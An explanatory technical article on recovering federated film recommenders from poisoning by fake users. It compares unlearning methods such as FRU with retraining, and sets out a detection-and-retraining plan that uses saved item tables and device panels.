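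Storing the update history on users' devices also lets an undetected fake user lie about its past updates. Suppose 100 users take part in a round and one of them reports a stored update 10,000 times as long as everyone else's. The average stored update, and therefore the server's next step, becomes about 100 times as long as normal. The server could prevent this by keeping a 32-byte cryptographic fingerprint of every update it receives, which would take 3.2 gigabytes for a million users and 100 rounds each. But it would then have to see individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation.

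### FRU's test against flipped updates

Yuan and colleagues tested FRU against malicious users who reverse their genuine updates, multiply them by a random factor and add a little noise. The server had the identities of all the malicious users. They used two recommenders: NCF, which computes scores with a neural network, and LightGCN, which combines the embeddings of users and items that have interacted. The table shows recommendation accuracy when 20% of users are malicious, measured as the hit ratio, which is the percentage of interactions held out of training whose item ranks in the user's top ten. Replay means averaging the remaining users' old updates without correcting them.

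| Recommender and dataset | Attacked | Replay | Retrained | FRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, MovieLens-100K | 49.0 | 45.3 | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| LightGCN, MovieLens-100K | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| NCF, Steam | 76.3 | 49.3 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| LightGCN, Steam | 86.5 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 93.8 |

FRU was also about seven times as fast as retraining. Its hit ratio was higher than retraining's in all four cases, and also in the four with 10% malicious users. This is suspicious, because retraining is the standard that FRU is meant to approach.

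A likely explanation is that the original schedule trained too long on each device. Retraining used 20 local passes per round, while FRU used two. Raising FRU's share of the local training from a tenth to three quarters lowered the hit ratio of NCF on MovieLens from 58.4 to 53.4. It would therefore be useful to compare FRU with retraining at two passes per round, which would take about as much work and need no history, but the FRU paper does not report this comparison.

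FRU is faster almost entirely because each device trains for less time, since it still repeats every round. If the server spends most of each round waiting for phones, FRU will save little time.

The test also does not show what happens under item promotion, where the lengths of the stored updates could be misleading. Suppose the target scores 3 above a user's liked item during the attack, but would score 3 below it in a clean model. The factor c in the genuine update for the target is then 0.95 instead of 0.05, so the stored update is about 20 times too long. If FRU rescales the whole item table at once, the excess is spread over all items. If the server applied the formula to each item separately, it could push the target far lower than retraining would.

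### Other removal methods for recommenders

Later methods mostly try to reduce storage or address problems other than attackers. *Federated Learning and Unlearning for Recommendation with Personalized Data Sharing* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two successors to FRU. CFRU stores a sample of the gradients, and CUFRU combines old gradients with new ones from the remaining users to improve the correction.

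FedShare is for users who have shared some of their interactions with the server and later withdraw them. The server keeps a few old item tables instead of a history of gradients. It uses them to work out how the withdrawn data shaped the item embeddings, then trains the embeddings away from that pattern while keeping them close to the remaining data. The server must have the data it is removing, so FedShare cannot remove the influence of a fake user who sends only false updates and shares no interactions. *FedAU2* (2025) instead removes users' private attributes from what the recommender has learned.

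Recovering from an attack is easier in a centralised recommender because the server has a record of who interacted with what, which a federated server lacks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendation Unlearning via Matrix Correction*, write the predictions as R · W, where R is this record and W contains the similarities between items. The server removes an attack by correcting both matrices, without retraining.

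No published work appears to test FedRecover on a recommender, and probably none tests Crab on one, so their performance there has to be inferred from the equations. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2024) groups Crab with FRU because both return to an earlier state, as a database does after a failed transaction. It also warns that storing every update is often infeasible with millions of clients.

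### Why clean item embeddings are not enough

Honest users trained their private embeddings against the poisoned items, so restoring the items alone would leave their recommendations wrong. In the earlier example of PoisonFRS, a user at (−0.5, 0.5) likes the popular item at (−0.6, 0.8), and the attack holds the target at (−1.8, 2.4). Suppose the device compares the liked item with the target. With a learning rate of 0.05, each training step moves the user embedding by

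0.05 · c · (1.2, −1.6)

because the device is trying to score the target below the liked item. After 15 steps on this pair, the user embedding is at about (0.04, −0.22). If the server now restores the clean items, this user scores the popular item −0.20 and the unpopular items −0.01. The user would see films that hardly anyone likes ranked above a favourite.

Each device can discard its user embedding pᵤ and, with little computation, train a new one on the user's own interactions, keeping the clean item embeddings fixed. It should also reset its user embedding before sending any updates for the recovery, because a genuine item update is a multiple of pᵤ, and a distorted pᵤ would reintroduce some of the poisoning into the item embeddings.

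The user embedding also makes Cao and colleagues' prediction formula less accurate. The formula corrects an old update for the change in the global model, but in a recommender the gradient depends on pᵤ too, which the server does not receive. Suppose two items have equal embeddings, so that c is 0.5, and the user embedding is a single number that was 1.0 in the original run but would be 0.6 in the recovery. The update for the comparison item was 0.5 and should now be 0.3. If the item embeddings are the same in both runs, the formula makes no correction and predicts 0.5, however accurate the curvature estimate is.

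This error would largely disappear if devices rebuilt their user embeddings from the current items each time they took part, as in the keyboard system Singhal and colleagues deployed. The user embedding would then depend only on the items and the user's data, so the correction for a change in the items would also account for the resulting change in the user embedding.

Storing the update history is easier than for large neural networks, because each user updates few items. An update for 100 items with 64 numbers each takes 25.6 kilobytes, so storing the updates of a million users who each take part in 100 rounds takes about 2.6 terabytes. But the history reveals which items each user updated. Within one upload, the updates for liked items and comparison items point in opposite directions, which separates the items into two groups. Over several rounds, the liked items recur while the comparison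 items change, so anyone who obtained the history could probably work out what each user had watched. Many devices also send updates for random items to hide their users' interactions, but this would not help much if the device chose new random items each time.

Some damage can also survive in genuine users' data. People watch films that the recommender shows them, so a successful promotion attack leads genuine users to watch the target film. A model retrained without the fake users would still learn from those views and could keep recommending the film. None of the recovery tests described here covers this effect, because their datasets do not change in response to the recommendations.

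### A recovery plan for a poisoned film recommender

Suppose a film service has 100,000 users and trains embeddings for 10,000 films over 300 rounds of 18 minutes, with 1,000 users in each round. The server saves a copy of the item table after every round, and the copies take up less than a gigabyte in total. The server has no user embeddings, so it cannot calculate hit ratios itself. Instead, once a day it queries a random panel of 1,000 devices for their top five films, using secure aggregation so that it receives only the totals.

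A film that only 40 people have watched is in nobody's top five after round 80, but in the top five of 60% of users (an HR@5 of 0.60) after round 160. The operator pauses training and has the devices hide the film from recommendations, which stops most of the harm at once. A genuine hit would also gain many views from outside the recommendation lists, so the operator checks those views and finds no increase. In the saved tables, the length of the film's embedding jumped from 0.3 to 8 between rounds 100 and 101, while the lengths for the most popular films stayed near 1.

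The server then examines every account that has updated the film since round 90. It looks for updates that are unusually long, match those of other accounts or do not lie along one line, and flags 15 accounts. Twelve are fake and three are genuine, though the operator cannot know this. Wrongly excluding a user from training does less harm here than in most federated systems, because the user can still download the item embeddings and get recommendations. The operator can therefore set a low threshold. The main risk is to the film's 40 real viewers, whose updates also push it upwards. If the server excludes most of them, the new model will recommend the film to hardly anyone.

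Restarting from the table saved after round 90 would take 210 rounds, or 63 hours, while retraining from scratch would take 90 hours. The difference is just over a day, and the fake accounts may have influenced the model undetected before the jump, so the operator retrains from scratch. During retraining, the service uses the table from round 90 with the film still hidden, and each device refits its user embedding to that table. FRU would save little time here, because waiting for phones takes up most of each round.

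Before retraining starts, the devices reset their user embeddings to new random values and exclude any views of the film that came from a recommendation after round 100. The server clips updates and limits the length of every item embedding to that of the longest popular-film embedding in the table from round 90. It also keeps newly created accounts out of training for now.

The server may have missed some fake users, so it monitors the film's embedding during these 300 rounds. If the embedding starts to rise unusually, the server pauses training, examines the accounts that have just updated the embedding, and resumes from a table saved before the rise. After the last round, each device refits its user embedding with the item embeddings fixed.

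For the final check, a new panel of 1,000 devices reports whether the film would be in their top five if it were not hidden. If none says yes, the operator can be 95% confident that the film's HR@5 is below 0.003. The panel could still miss an attack on a small group. If the film were in the top five for one user in a thousand, a single panel would miss it 37% of the time, but three separate panels would all miss it only 5% of the time. The operator also compares accuracy on held-out views with its level before the attack, and searches the saved tables for other obscure films whose embeddings changed suddenly, since the same accounts may have promoted more than one. If none of these checks finds a problem, the service releases the new model and stops hiding the film, but continues the daily panels.
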